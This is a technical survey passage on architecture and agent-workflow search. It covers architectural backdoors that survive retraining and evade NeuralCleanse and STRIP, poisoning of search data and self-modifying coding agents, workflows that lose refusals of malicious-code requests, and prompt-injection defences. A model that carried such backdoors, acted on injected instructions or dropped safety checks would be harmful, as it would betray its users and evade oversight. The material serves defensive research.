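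Zhu and colleagues tested a faster substitute for PGD in their search, which favours designs whose output changes little when the image changes. One version of the search finds the image change with ten steps of PGD, and the other adds random noise. The noise version took 0.5 GPU days instead of 4.3. With ordinary training, the two resulting designs had nearly the same accuracy under FGSM, about 54%. But after adversarial training, they differed by about five points under 20-step PGD. The design from the PGD version kept 52.7% accuracy and the one from the noise version 47.5%, which is below the 50.5% that Zhu and colleagues list for DARTS.

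Another shortcut is to prepare attacked images in advance with a different network and test every candidate on them. *NERO-Net* names two earlier evolutionary searches that did this and argues that it is no substitute for attacking each candidate. Results from Dong and colleagues, who tested five searched designs, including RACL, support that view. On images prepared against a VGG network, all five kept between 82% and 83% accuracy, barely less than on clean images. When PGD was used to attack each design directly, accuracy ranged from 39% to 49%. PC-DARTS came second on the prepared images but second to last under direct attack, so a search that relied on prepared images could easily pick the wrong design.

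Weak attacks can also mislead the final evaluation. In the ARNAS paper's comparison, a design produced by ABanditNAS, a 2020 search, keeps 81.3% accuracy under FGSM, far more than any other design. Its accuracy falls to 50.5% under 20 steps of PGD, 45.7% under 100 steps and 16.0% under AutoAttack. Even ResNet-18 keeps 43.2% under AutoAttack.

The ARNAS paper makes a similar mistake with its own design. It claims that searched networks can cope with harder tasks, based partly on results from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. The ARNAS design keeps 50.0% accuracy on this set under FGSM, compared with 27.8% for a hand-designed WideResNet. Under 20-step PGD, however, ARNAS keeps 21.5%, P-DARTS 22.7% and the WideResNet 24.8%. ARNAS drops from first place to last, so these results don't support the claim.

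A search can use less computation without relying on a weak attack throughout. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, describe evolutionary searches that use fast tests for most candidates and reserve the slow ones for a few. This still goes wrong if the fast test rejects the best designs early. A sensible precaution is to run the strong attack on a random sample of the rejected candidates and check whether the two tests rank them similarly.

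### Searched and hand-designed robust networks

ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 are fairly easy baselines to beat on robustness, because they were designed for accuracy. More recent networks have been designed by hand for robustness. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* lists a reshaped wide residual network called WRN-34-R and a family called RobustResNets, whose design rules came from a large study of trained networks. A search that beats a standard ResNet may not beat these networks.

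The largest searched network from that paper, the strongest discussed here, reached 60.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The best robust network in the VanillaBench collection, very probably hand-designed, reaches 64%. Other hand-designed networks may do better, since the collection may not include the strongest entry on RobustBench.

This doesn't prove that people design more robust wiring than searches do. RobustBench, which has almost 100 entries for this type of attack, ranks complete trained models, and their training can differ as much as their wiring. The version of WRN-34-R in the ARNAS comparison, for instance, was trained on 500,000 extra images. A fair comparison would give the best searched and hand-designed networks the same data, training recipe and amount of computation. But the cause of the difference hardly matters to a developer who just needs a robust image classifier.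 Downloading one of the top models from the leaderboard takes less computation than running a search and will probably give a better result.

### Many robust models from one supernet

A search is easier to justify when a developer needs many networks of different sizes, for example to run on phones, cameras and servers. Repairing the networks separately requires a round of adversarial training for each. *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) instead trains a single supernet and takes all the networks from it, in principle more than 10<sup>19</sup>.

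Unlike DARTS, ProARD keeps the supernet's weights. The selected network inherits them and needs no retraining, so making the supernet more robust also makes the deployed model more robust. This largely removes the distinction between in-search and post-search remedies, because the same training prepares the candidates for selection and gives the selected network its final weights.

The program first trains the largest network adversarially for 300 epochs. This network then acts as a teacher for the smaller ones, called students. A student *S* learns to match the teacher *T* on clean and attacked images by minimising

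$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x),T(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x+\delta),T(x)\big)$$

where KL measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are, and α sets the balance between clean and attacked images.

If the program samples students of every size from the beginning, even the most accurate one is about 13 points less accurate than a separately trained ResNet-50. ProARD therefore introduces smaller students gradually. Only the width of the layers varies for the first 120 epochs. The number of layers begins to vary in the next 120, and the internal width of each block in the last 120.

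To choose a network for a particular device, Mousavi and colleagues measured the accuracy and robustness of 2,000 student networks and trained a small predictor to estimate both for the rest. An evolutionary search then uses the predictor to find the best student within a given computing budget. Choosing a network for a new device requires only another search, which is quick.

The table compares the chosen students with separately trained networks of similar size under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. The separate networks learned from a robust WideResNet teacher.

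| Data and type of network | Separate: ordinary accuracy | Separate: PGD | ProARD: ordinary accuracy | ProARD: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 86.0% | 52.6% | 87.0% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 81.2% | 50.5% | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 55.3% | 26.5% | 60.1% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet | 54.9% | 28.7% | 55.3% | 27.8% |

ProARD is slightly more robust on CIFAR-10 and slightly less robust on CIFAR-100. Its MobileNets have about 25% more weights than the separate ones. Mousavi and colleagues evaluated the students only with FGSM and PGD, and testing with AutoAttack could change differences this small.

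The main benefit is reduced computation. Mousavi and colleagues report that for 50 devices, ProARD needs one sixtieth of the GPU time of separate training. This implies that preparing the whole supernet takes slightly less GPU time than repairing a single network, which is surprising for a process that takes 660 epochs. This may be because the comparison counts training the large WideResNet teacher again for every device, when a developer could train it once and reuse it. In that case, the real saving would be smaller.

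The saving also depends on the number of devices, because each additional device needs its own repair but adds hardly any compute to the supernet. Even on the reported figures, separate repairs would take about 12 times as much compute as ProARD for ten devices, but only 1.2 times as much for one.

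## What if someone has tampered with the search?

The weaknesses described so far were accidents, but an attacker can also produce a bad design on purpose. One way is to publish a design whose wiring carries a hidden weakness, which puts developers who reuse published cells at risk. Another is to corrupt the data that guide someone else's search, which puts developers who haven't checked their data at risk. Retraining the weights is a poor fix for either attack, because the damage is in the wiring.

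### A trigger that needs no weights

An ordinary backdoor sits in the weights, where retraining can remove it. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can put one in the wiring instead. They added a branch that runs from the raw image to a late layer and contains a fixed detector with no trainable weights. If *f*<sub>w</sub> is the part of the network before that layer and *h*<sub>w</sub> the part after it, the altered network computes

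$$F_w(x)=h_w\big(f_w(x)+d(x)\big)$$

where *d*(*x*) is the detector's output. For an ordinary image *d*(*x*) is zero, or close to it, and the network behaves as if the branch were absent. When a small checkerboard appears in one corner of the image, *d*(*x*) becomes large and swamps whatever the later layers would otherwise have received.

The formula also shows why retraining doesn't help. If *d*(*x*) is zero on every training image, the loss and its gradient are exactly those of the unaltered network, so training does nothing to counter the branch, however long it runs. The weights can learn to cancel the branch only if the detector sometimes fires by mistake during training, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues saw this happen with some of their designs. Adversarial training is unlikely to help much either, since a black-and-white checkerboard is a far larger alteration than the 8/255 that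 such training usually covers.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their branch with two backdoors stored in the weights, one planted through poisoned training data and one made by editing the weights directly. All three worked when the victim used the attacker's model unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the model with the branch scored 80.2% on ordinary images and 10.0% on images with the trigger, no better than guessing.

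The backdoors differed once the victim changed the weights. In one test, the attacker supplied a classifier of German traffic signs and the victim fine-tuned it on Belgian ones. The backdoor disappeared from the edited weights after one epoch and from the poisoned model more slowly, but the branch kept working. In another test, the victim discarded all the weights and trained the same architecture on photographs of twelve celebrities. Over 50 repetitions, the two weight backdoors had no effect, while the branch still cut accuracy to the level of guessing. In one example, the model labelled every face with the trigger as Will Smith.

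The attacker could not have chosen that label, because they don't know which weights the victim will end up with and the later layers treat all the classes alike. An attacker can use this kind of branch to cause errors, but not to choose which wrong answer the model gives. That requires more elaborate wiring, which should also be easier to notice.

### Using a search to find weak wiring

People built that branch by hand, but Bober-Irizar and colleagues also tried to find one automatically by changing the DARTS objective to favour cells that do worse when the trigger is present. The effect was too small to change many of the model's answers, and a few epochs of fine-tuning removed it. The only backdoors from this search that survived relied on pixel values no real image contains, such as negative ones, so a simple range check on the inputs would block them. The researchers suspect that the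 DARTS search space is too limited to express a good trigger detector.

Pang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, got further with a different kind of trigger. (Most of them had also worked on the comparison of searched and hand-designed models.) Their method, EVAS, relies on a trigger generator, a small second network that produces a separate alteration for each image. The attacker looks for a design *a* and a generator *g* that make

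$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f_a(x;w_a),y\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(f_a(g(x);w_a),t\big)\Big]$$

small, where *w*<sub>a</sub> stands for the weights that the victim gets by training *a* on clean data. This is the backdoor objective from the first section with one change. The attacker now chooses the design and leaves the weights to the victim.

Finding a vulnerable design directly would mean training a network and a generator for every candidate. EVAS instead estimates each candidate's vulnerability by measuring how easily a generator could learn to fool a copy of it that has random weights. Because the score doesn't depend on trained weights, the search favours weaknesses that don't depend on them either. Across 900 random designs, the score correlated strongly with the success of the finished attack but only weakly with ordinary accuracy, so an attacker can find a vulnerable design that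 still looks good.

The search covered the same 15,625 small cells as the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. The table shows how often the attack worked on CIFAR-10 against ResNet-18, two cells picked at random and the design EVAS found. The victim used only clean data throughout. For the last two columns, the attacker kept using the old generator after the victim changed the weights.

| Design | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success at first | After fine-tuning | After retraining from scratch |
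|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAS | 94.3% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 96.1% | 59.7% | 53.9% | 31.2% |
| Random cell I | 91.9% | 53.2% | 45.8% | 39.7% |
| Random cell II | 92.1% | 47.0% | 45.2% | 45.0% |

The EVAS design is clearly the easiest to attack, even after retraining. But the attack also succeeds 60% of the time against ResNet-18, where nobody planted a backdoor. The attack trains its generator on the finished network, so much of its effect is probably ordinary evasion.

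Designs that EVAS didn't find also stay vulnerable after retraining. The EVAS design kept 79% of its original attack success, while the second random cell kept 96%. On CIFAR-100, all four designs kept between 81% and 84%, and the retrained EVAS design was only five points easier to attack than ResNet-18. The search seems to have found an unusually vulnerable design, much of whose weakness carries over to new weights, rather than to have hidden a switch in the architecture. The hand-built branch is such a switch, and retraining didn't weaken it.

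Standard backdoor defences did badly against EVAS. Filtering the training data doesn't help, because the data are clean. NeuralCleanse inspects a trained model for a small alteration that pushes images of other classes into one particular class. It flags a class that scores above 2, but the EVAS target classes scored between 0.6 and 0.9. STRIP inspects inputs as they arrive, mixing each image with a clean one and checking whether the model's prediction stays unusually stable. Its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.51, about what random guessing would give. Both methods are designed to detect a single trigger that works on any image, whereas EVAS makes a new trigger for each image.

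Pruning and fine-tuning together lowered the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 72.6%. Pang and colleagues call the effect of this repair limited, which is fair for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But on small ImageNet pictures, the success rate fell from 55.8% to 32.6%, leaving the EVAS design only five points worse than a ResNet-18 given the same repair.

When an attacker could also slip a few images into the fine-tuning data, the success rate rose to about 100% with triggers in as little as 0.01% of those data, or five images in every 50,000. The experiment tested only the EVAS design, so it doesn't show how much the wiring contributed.

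### Checking and editing the wiring

If new weights don't remove the problem, the developer has to inspect the architecture. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that a hand-built branch needs a direct path from the input to the output side of the network, with no trainable weights that could cancel it. A program can search for such a path, and since an ordinary image classifier has little use for one, the developer can reject any architecture that contains it. They can also compute the range of values each component can produce and look for components whose output always stays between the same constants.

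Inspecting the wiring by eye is less reliable, especially for searched designs, which are already irregular. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a user study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch. The same researchers found that their own backdoor kept a 96.2% success rate after complete retraining on ImageNet, compared with less than 2% for a backdoor stored in the weights.

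The developer also has to check the graph that will run, because a compromised compiler or export tool can add the branch after everyone has reviewed the source code. Even then, Childress and colleagues expect static inspection and testing to catch mainly the obvious branches. An attacker can split the trigger logic across many layers so that no single part looks odd, and formal proofs about the graph don't yet scale to large models.

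Nobody knows how common the problem is in practice. The survey describes a public scanner, Guardian, that has examined 4.47 million versions of models shared online and flagged 51,700 models for issues of all kinds. Some of the flagged files contain structures that resemble architectural backdoors, but no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them.

Searched cells allow a simpler precaution. A DARTS design is a list of 16 choices, each consisting of an operation and the node it reads from. A developer can copy the list and build the network with their own code, which excludes any branch that isn't on the list.

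This does not work against EVAS, whose design uses only standard operations. The vulnerability comes from how those operations are combined, and results in an appendix to the EVAS paper may point to a repair. Pang and colleagues tried all 32 combinations of 1×1 and 3×3 convolutions on five connections in their design. The attack's success rate ranged from 48% to 87% and exceeded 70% for only two versions. The most vulnerable version appears to be the EVAS design itself, since its ordinary accuracy matches to the last digit.

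Changing the size of any one of its five convolutions lowers the success rate from 87% to between 48% and 60%, roughly the same as ResNet-18's, and reduces ordinary accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

A developer could therefore swap one convolution in a borrowed cell, retrain it and remove most of the extra weakness without finding out whether the cell was malicious. Pang and colleagues don't propose this, and the evidence for it comes from only one design on one dataset, apparently with a single measurement per version. The measurements are also noisy (the same design seems to have scored 81.5% in the main test). An attacker who expected the swap could also look for a design that stays weak after small edits.

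Alternatively, the developer can run their own search, with a search space and code they trust. An attacker then can't supply a finished design, but may still be able to influence which design the search picks.

### Corrupting what the search learns from

An attacker can tamper with the search by adding harmful operations to the search space, the list from which the program chooses. *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search* (2021) introduced attacks of this kind on ENAS that need no access to the training data. In later tests of the idea, two bad additions raised the test error of the resulting networks from about 20% to 90%. No developer would deploy a network with that error rate, and anyone who read the list of operations would have a good chance of finding the cause.

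Corrupted data are harder to spot. They can also do damage twice in a search like DARTS, which uses the data both to fit the model weights and to rank the operations. *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (Coalson, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how much this matters.

Their preprint covered only DARTS on CIFAR-10. They altered 1%, 5% or 10% of the images, ran the search, and then trained the chosen design from scratch on clean data, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the design itself. The first attack made small, calculated changes to the images, intended to steer the search towards bad operations. The second added random noise, and the third gave images random labels. The table shows the test accuracy of the finished networks, averaged over five runs.

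| Share of data altered | Crafted changes | Random noise | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.07% | 97.15% | 97.05% |
| 5% | 97.07% | 97.19% | 96.20% |
| 10% | 97.18% | 97.06% | 96.37% |

With clean data, the search produced networks that scored 97.20%. The crafted changes barely affected that score and were no better than noise, but random labels on 5% of the images lowered it by a full point. Designs picked at random from the same space averaged 96.88%. That is about two thirds of a point better than the search did with the wrong labels, so a developer in this position would have done better to skip the search, which improved on random designs by only about a third of a point even with clean data.

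The worst cell found using mislabelled data had one convolution, and all its other operations were skip connections. Coalson and colleagues suggest that DARTS selects skip connections when images and labels contradict each other because they are less likely to add further error. In their preprint, they measured only ordinary accuracy. If skip connections make a cell easier to attack, mislabelled data could also lead a search to more vulnerable designs, but a separate experiment would be needed to test this.

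The researchers give two reasons why the crafted changes failed. First, they had calculated the changes against particular supernets, and the changes didn't transfer well to the victim's supernet, which had different weights. Second, the attack worked against the search's own objective, and even when 10% of the images were altered, clean images outnumbered them nine to one. Wrong labels avoid the second problem because they don't steer the search towards any particular design, but make every comparison between designs less reliable.

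There may also be a more basic reason. DARTS passes on only one design out of about 10<sup>18</sup>, equivalent to 60 yes-or-no answers, and tampering with the search data can affect the deployed model only through those answers. EVAS shows that even a much smaller space contains designs useful to an attacker, but there the attacker ran the search and didn't have to steer it from outside.

The version that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in December 2025 tests four search methods against four poisoning attacks and adds CIFAR-100. The preprint had called DARTS surprisingly robust to the crafted changes, but the published paper calls NAS only "seemingly" robust. Accuracy still falls very little, even when the attacker alters a lot of data. But developers run these searches to gain a few percentage points, and poisoning can take away a substantial part of that gain.

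In the published study, corrupting the data did the most harm to methods that train their candidates, because they depend most on the data. It did the least harm to training-free methods, which score untrained networks. That resistance is of little use, because their designs performed about as well as random picks, so the search was gaining nothing from the data that corruption could take away.

Coalson and colleagues also found that a search can produce better designs even when it runs on unrelated images such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This suggests that a developer whose data come from strangers could take a simple precaution by searching on a small dataset they trust and using the strangers' data only for the final training, after filtering. The design might be slightly worse than one fitted to the real task.

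The developer can also test for damage after the search by training the winner and a few random designs from the same space on data they trust, then dropping the winner if it doesn't do better. For DARTS, each extra design takes about 1.5 GPU days to train. When the gap is a third of a point, a single run of each can't show which design is better, so the test is better at catching serious damage.

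### Agents that rewrite themselves

An automated search over an agent's harness can pass on poison in many more forms, because it passes on the text and code it has written, and it can write nearly anything. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested the consequences in coding agents that modify themselves. Such an agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks, studies the results, edits its own prompts or tools, and repeats this over many generations. The underlying language model stays fixed.

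The title refers to a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who described a compiler that puts its own backdoor back in whenever someone recompiles it from clean source code. Roesner and Kohno asked whether an attacker could do something similar to a self-modifying agent by supplying only the benchmark. The agent starts clean, and the attacker can't directly change its code or its model.

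Researchers tried this kind of tampering on three published systems, and in some conditions it worked. After the agents evolved on tasks that in effect rewarded an insecure habit, later versions showed the same habit on neutral tasks that didn't require it. In one of the systems, Hyperagents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent wrote instructions for its successors that often led them to skip checking that a website was genuine.

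However, the attack was unreliable. Several of the insecure habits that Roesner and Kohno tried never took hold, and the outcome depended on the model and on details of the agent that an attacker doesn't control. The Darwin Gödel Machine, another of the systems, became contaminated only after the researchers rewrote one of its internal prompts, which a real attacker could not have done.

Roesner and Kohno let poisoned agents evolve further on clean tasks, and on general security tasks, and found that the bad behavior often persisted. A plausible reason is that if none of the new tasks exposes the behavior, removing it doesn't improve the score. This resembles the case of the hand-built branch, where clean images gave training nothing to correct.

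Because the defences they tried only partly worked, Roesner and Kohno argue that developers should design self-modifying agents to resist such attacks from the start. The failed attacks suggest one way to do this. The original prompt of the Darwin Gödel Machine tells the agent to improve its general abilities and not to write fixes for particular tasks. Its developers added this rule to prevent overfitting and to stop the agent from gaming its scores unprompted, but it also made the system hard to poison.

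Developers can also inspect the benchmark. Roesner and Kohno note that tasks that openly reward a vulnerability are easier to detect than tasks that merely induce it, so reading the scoring rule isn't enough. Developers can learn more by writing a secure solution to each task and checking whether it passes. If only insecure code can pass, the task shouldn't guide a search, whether someone planted it or just wrote it badly.

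### Which remedy reaches which tampering

A developer can deal with a hand-built branch after the search, by inspecting the graph or rebuilding the network from its list of operations. Running the search again is unnecessary, and it wouldn't help if the attacker's tools add the branch each time the developer exports a model. For a design like the one EVAS found, the developer can edit the wiring and retrain, or run an independent search. An independent search takes more compute but doesn't depend on guessing which edit will help.

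If someone has poisoned the search data, the developer has to fix the search itself by cleaning or replacing the data and searching again. A random design from the same search space is a reasonable substitute when searching would gain only a fraction of a point. If the same data was also used in the final training, the weights need repair too, because a better design doesn't correct what the model learned from wrong labels.

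A developer can do the equivalent of a new search for a contaminated agent by going back to a version from before the bad benchmark and evolving it again on tasks that someone has checked. This is possible only if the developer kept the old versions and, for each one, a record of the tasks it was evolved on.

Searching for robustness, as RobNet and ARNAS do, would not reliably catch any of this. Those searches test candidates against small input changes, such as those PGD produces, and a detector that responds only to a checkerboard would pass. They also don't verify their data, so an attacker who corrupts the labels corrupts the robustness scores as well as the accuracy.

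## Can safety be added to an automatically designed agent afterwards?

An automated search can make an agent less safe even without tampering. Developers who discover this after the search can add a safety instruction to the finished agent or put a protective layer around it. When researchers added an instruction to a workflow produced by a search, it restored only a small part of the lost safety. Protective layers have done much better in tests on ordinary agents, especially when a second search fitted the layer to the model and the task.

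### How a search designs an agent

A search for an agent follows the same loop as an architecture search, except that a language model writes each new version of the harness or workflow.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, describe a search of this kind for workflows. A workflow is a program that calls a language model in several steps, each with its own prompt. AFlow keeps the language model fixed and changes only the prompts and the code that connects the steps. It can also use ready-made building blocks, such as Ensemble, which compares several answers and picks one. If *G*(*W*, *T*) is the score of workflow *W* on task *T*, and *S* is the search space, AFlow looks for

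$$W^*=\arg\max_{W\in S}\;G(W,T)$$

AFlow scores candidates on 20% of the tasks (the search split) and tests the winner on the other 80% (the held-out split). It runs a blank workflow on the search split five times and keeps only the problems whose scores vary most.

Each round begins with the choice of an earlier workflow to improve. AFlow picks workflow *i*, with score *s*<sub>i</sub>, from a shortlist of *n* with probability

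$$P_i=\frac{\lambda}{n}+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\exp\big(\alpha(s_i-s_{\max})\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\alpha(s_j-s_{\max})\big)}$$

where λ is 0.2 and α is 0.4. If three workflows score 90, 88 and 85 points, AFlow picks them 57%, 29% and 13% of the time. The blank workflow always stays on the shortlist, so the search can start afresh if it gets stuck.

A language model then reads the chosen workflow, a record of which earlier changes to it helped, and logs of the workflow's answers beside the correct ones. The model writes a new version, which AFlow runs several times and scores. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that a search of 20 rounds cost about $44 and produced a Python script. A developer can afford to repeat the search at that price.

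### A better programmer that refuses less

AFlow's score measures only success on the task. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how this affects safety. They ran AFlow for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the language model. Then they gave the original one-step workflow and the winning workflow 160 requests for malicious code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark. Finally, they added a sentence to the winning workflow's Ensemble step telling it to avoid unsafe or harmful solutions.

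| Measure | Before the search | After the search | With the safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems solved | 81.6% | 93.3% | Not reported |
| Malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Malicious requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The original workflow was already unsafe, but the search made it much less safe. Refused requests fell from 58 to 9, and successful attacks rose from 87 to 133. HumanEval contains no malicious requests, so the search did not select for refusing them.

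The winning workflow generates three answers independently and uses the Ensemble step to choose one. Shao and colleagues found that this harmless-looking step can favour a more detailed answer even when it is more dangerous. In one case, it passed over a harmless simulation and chose code that really communicated with an attacker's server.

This effect could be strong enough to roughly explain the observed refusal rate of 5.6%. If each of the three attempts refused 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, all three would refuse only 4.8% of the time. A step that always preferred an answer to a refusal would therefore refuse 4.8% of the time, while a majority vote would refuse about 30% of the time. But the attempts are probably not fully independent, because the same model answers the same request each time, so the prompts that the search wrote may also have contributed to the low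 refusal rate.

The safety instruction recovered 12 of the 49 lost refusals and prevented 9 of the 46 additional successful attacks. Shao and colleagues call it a "patch-style" fix, since a person first has to notice the problem and work out which step causes it. A developer can't easily write the instruction in advance, because nobody knows which steps the search will produce.

Their repairs to other kinds of self-improving agents were also incomplete. One coding agent, which reused lessons from its past work, refused 99.4% of RedCode-Gen requests before it had any lessons and 54.4% afterwards. Telling it to treat the lessons as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%, without reducing its success on a sample of 50 programming tasks. Another model's score on a safety test fell from 64.0% to 59.5% after it trained itself on its own exercises. Further training on 1,000 examples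 of safe behaviour raised the score to 62.8%, recovering a larger share of a much smaller loss.

### Layers written by experts

A protective layer can inspect what the agent reads, check each tool call before it runs, and block or change the call. It doesn't rely on the agent to follow an instruction, and it leaves the language model unchanged.

Such layers have to deal with two kinds of attack. In a direct attack, the user asks for something harmful. In an indirect attack, also called indirect prompt injection, the user's request is harmless, but someone has hidden instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent reads.

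CaMeL, DRIFT and Progent are fixed layers designed by experts. CaMeL separates the model that plans the work from the one that reads untrusted content, and tracks where data came from. DRIFT makes a plan in advance, checks each tool call against it and isolates suspicious content in the tools' results. Progent turns the user's request into a list of the permissions it needs and blocks everything else.

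A single fixed safety layer can be too strict for one model and too weak for another. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CaMeL with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, which already resists most attacks. CaMeL reduced the success rate of indirect attacks from 7.6% to 3.8%, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 84.5% to 63.3%.

### Searching for a layer

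EvoSafeHarness searches for a separate layer for each combination of model and domain. A layer consists of written safety policies and a program that enforces them. The search begins with no defence and a set of principles taken from CaMeL and DRIFT. A language model called the Designer then writes a new layer, using the scores and recorded failures of earlier ones. Candidates that pass a review face progressively larger sets of tasks, so clearly inferior ones drop out early. The search ranks layers by

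$$\text{score}=100\,(U-\text{ASR})$$

where *U* is the share of harmless tasks completed and ASR is the attack success rate, pooled over direct and indirect attacks. A layer that refuses everything scores zero.

Li and colleagues tested five language models in three simulated domains: file management, finance and telecom customer service. They ran fifteen searches, each with 60 training tasks, and tested each winner on 100 held-out tasks. The table shows averages over all fifteen searches.

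| Layer | Harmless tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 50.9% | 40.4% | 37.5 |
| CaMeL | 69.7% | 44.3% | 31.1% | 32.0 |
| DRIFT | 77.1% | 49.3% | 35.2% | 34.9 |
| Progent | 56.4% | 14.7% | 6.3% | 45.9 |
| EvoSafeHarness | 79.8% | 12.6% | 7.4% | 69.8 |

Progent stopped about as many attacks as EvoSafeHarness, but agents using Progent completed far fewer harmless tasks. By this score, CaMeL and DRIFT were worse than no defence. EvoSafeHarness reduced usefulness by 3.3 points, but that is only about 15 of 450 tasks, so the true loss could be anywhere from close to zero to about 8 points.

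The comparison favours the searched layers because they had training tasks from the same benchmark, while Li and colleagues adapted each expert-written layer to the test once and used that version everywhere. CaMeL was also built to stop injected instructions, so its poor record on direct attacks is unsurprising. The results are good evidence for tailoring a layer to its job. Testing whether a search tailors better than a person would require giving an expert the same 60 tasks and a similar amount of time.

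Much of the improvement comes from checking what the agent is about to do instead of looking for suspicious text. In one finance test, hidden instructions turned the user's order to buy 45 shares into an order to sell. The layer did not detect the hidden instructions, but it blocked the sale because the user had asked to buy.

Other rules may be too broad for real use. One finance layer blocks selling an asset in combination with paying an outside account, because the two steps together can drain a customer's money. Customers also sell assets to pay bills, but the test contained no such case, so blocking these payments couldn't lower the score.

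### The reviewer

A search can raise its score by fitting the layer to its own test tasks. For example, one telecom layer protected personal data only when the agent used tools with two particular names. This worked in every search task that used those tools, but a tool with another name could have exposed the same data.

To prevent this, a second language model, the Criticizer, reviews each layer before testing. It receives the layer and a description of the domain, but not the search tasks, the earlier scores or the Designer's reasoning. For each rule, it looks for an easy way around it, such as renaming a file, rewording an instruction or using an equivalent tool. If a rule can be bypassed this way, the Designer has to revise it.

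Li and colleagues repeated three searches without the reviewer, all for the language model Kimi-K2.5. The table compares the scores.

| Domain | Search split, reviewed | Search split, unreviewed | Held-out split, reviewed | Held-out split, unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65 | 65 | 69.0 | 50.5 |
| Telecom | 85 | 95 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| Files | 35 | 45 | 81.4 | 50.5 |

The unreviewed layers did as well or better on the tasks that guided the search, but worse on the held-out tasks in all three domains. In telecom, the rule with the two tool names explains the higher search score. In finance, an audit found no such rules in either layer, so the 18.6-point difference must have another cause.

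The file-management result is weaker evidence than it looks. In the main experiment, a search for the same model and domain used an earlier version of the reviewer, and the layer it produced scored only 51.4 on the held-out tasks, almost the same as the unreviewed layer and 30 points below the other reviewed one. Each entry in the table comes from a single search, so some of the apparent benefit could be luck. The reviewer is still a sound idea, and a developer can also apply it by hand by renaming the files and tools in a test and rerunning it.

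A general search without these precautions produced a safety layer that scored worse than no defence. Li and colleagues adapted Meta-Harness, which normally optimises task performance, to search for a safety layer for GLM-5.2. On the Agent-SafetyBench benchmark, the model scored 47.3 with this layer, 52.0 with no defence and 61.9 with EvoSafeHarness.

### Where attacks still get through

The searched layers reduced the number of successful attacks from 479 to 105 out of 1,050, but some serious failures remained. DeepSeek V4-Flash accounted for 31 of the 105 in file management alone, where direct attacks against it still succeeded 74% of the time.

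The layer did not reduce three kinds of harm. Scam messages to clients succeeded in 9 of 15 attempts with or without it, and there was also no improvement for soliciting options trades or for a type of telecom fraud. In these cases the agent performs a permitted action, such as emailing a client, and the harm is in the content of the message, which a check on the recipient or the tool can't detect.

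Li and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on the layer for GLM-5.2. Another language model rewrote each injected instruction up to 16 times, using a record of the agent's actions and a verdict on whether the attack had worked. The success rate stayed at 10.7% for the first two rewrites, rose to 14.3% after four and 17.9% after eight, and then did not change.

These percentages match 3, 4 and 5 successes out of 28, so the test may have covered only 28 tasks. If so, the true rate after 16 attempts could plausibly be from 8% to 36%. The attacker also controlled only one channel and didn't read the layer's code. Someone who obtained the code could look for gaps in it directly.

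### Do layers transfer between models?

*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a safety layer needs a new search after every model upgrade, as it would if it worked with only one model. The method, Safety Harness Evolution, divides the layer into a system prompt, a set of rules, a memory of past failures and a policy for using tools. After each failure, a language model attributes it to one of these parts and proposes a limited edit. The search keeps an edit only if safety improves and usefulness doesn't fall.

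Qu and colleagues evolved a defence layer for DeepSeek-V3.2 on 15 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, then tested it on 185 others. Attacks succeeded 34.6% of the time with no defence, 8.6% with the hand-written layer that the search started from, and 5.5% with the evolved layer, so the search contributed only about a tenth of the reduction. The search improved usefulness more. Of the tasks they could do safely, agents under attack completed 38.7% with no defence, 33.5% with the starting layer, and 47.6% with the evolved layer.

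GPT-5.5 both edited the layer and judged these results, so the edits could have been tailored to its judgments. A second benchmark, AgentHarm, used a different judge and tasks that were not used in the search. The harm score on AgentHarm fell from 19.8% with the starting layer to 9.8% with the evolved one, which makes it less likely that the improvement was specific to one judge.

Qu and colleagues then applied the evolved layer unchanged to Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7. They report that it generally made these agents safer than they were with no defence, with a similar balance between safety and usefulness. A developer who changes models can reasonably start with the old layer, but needs to test it again.

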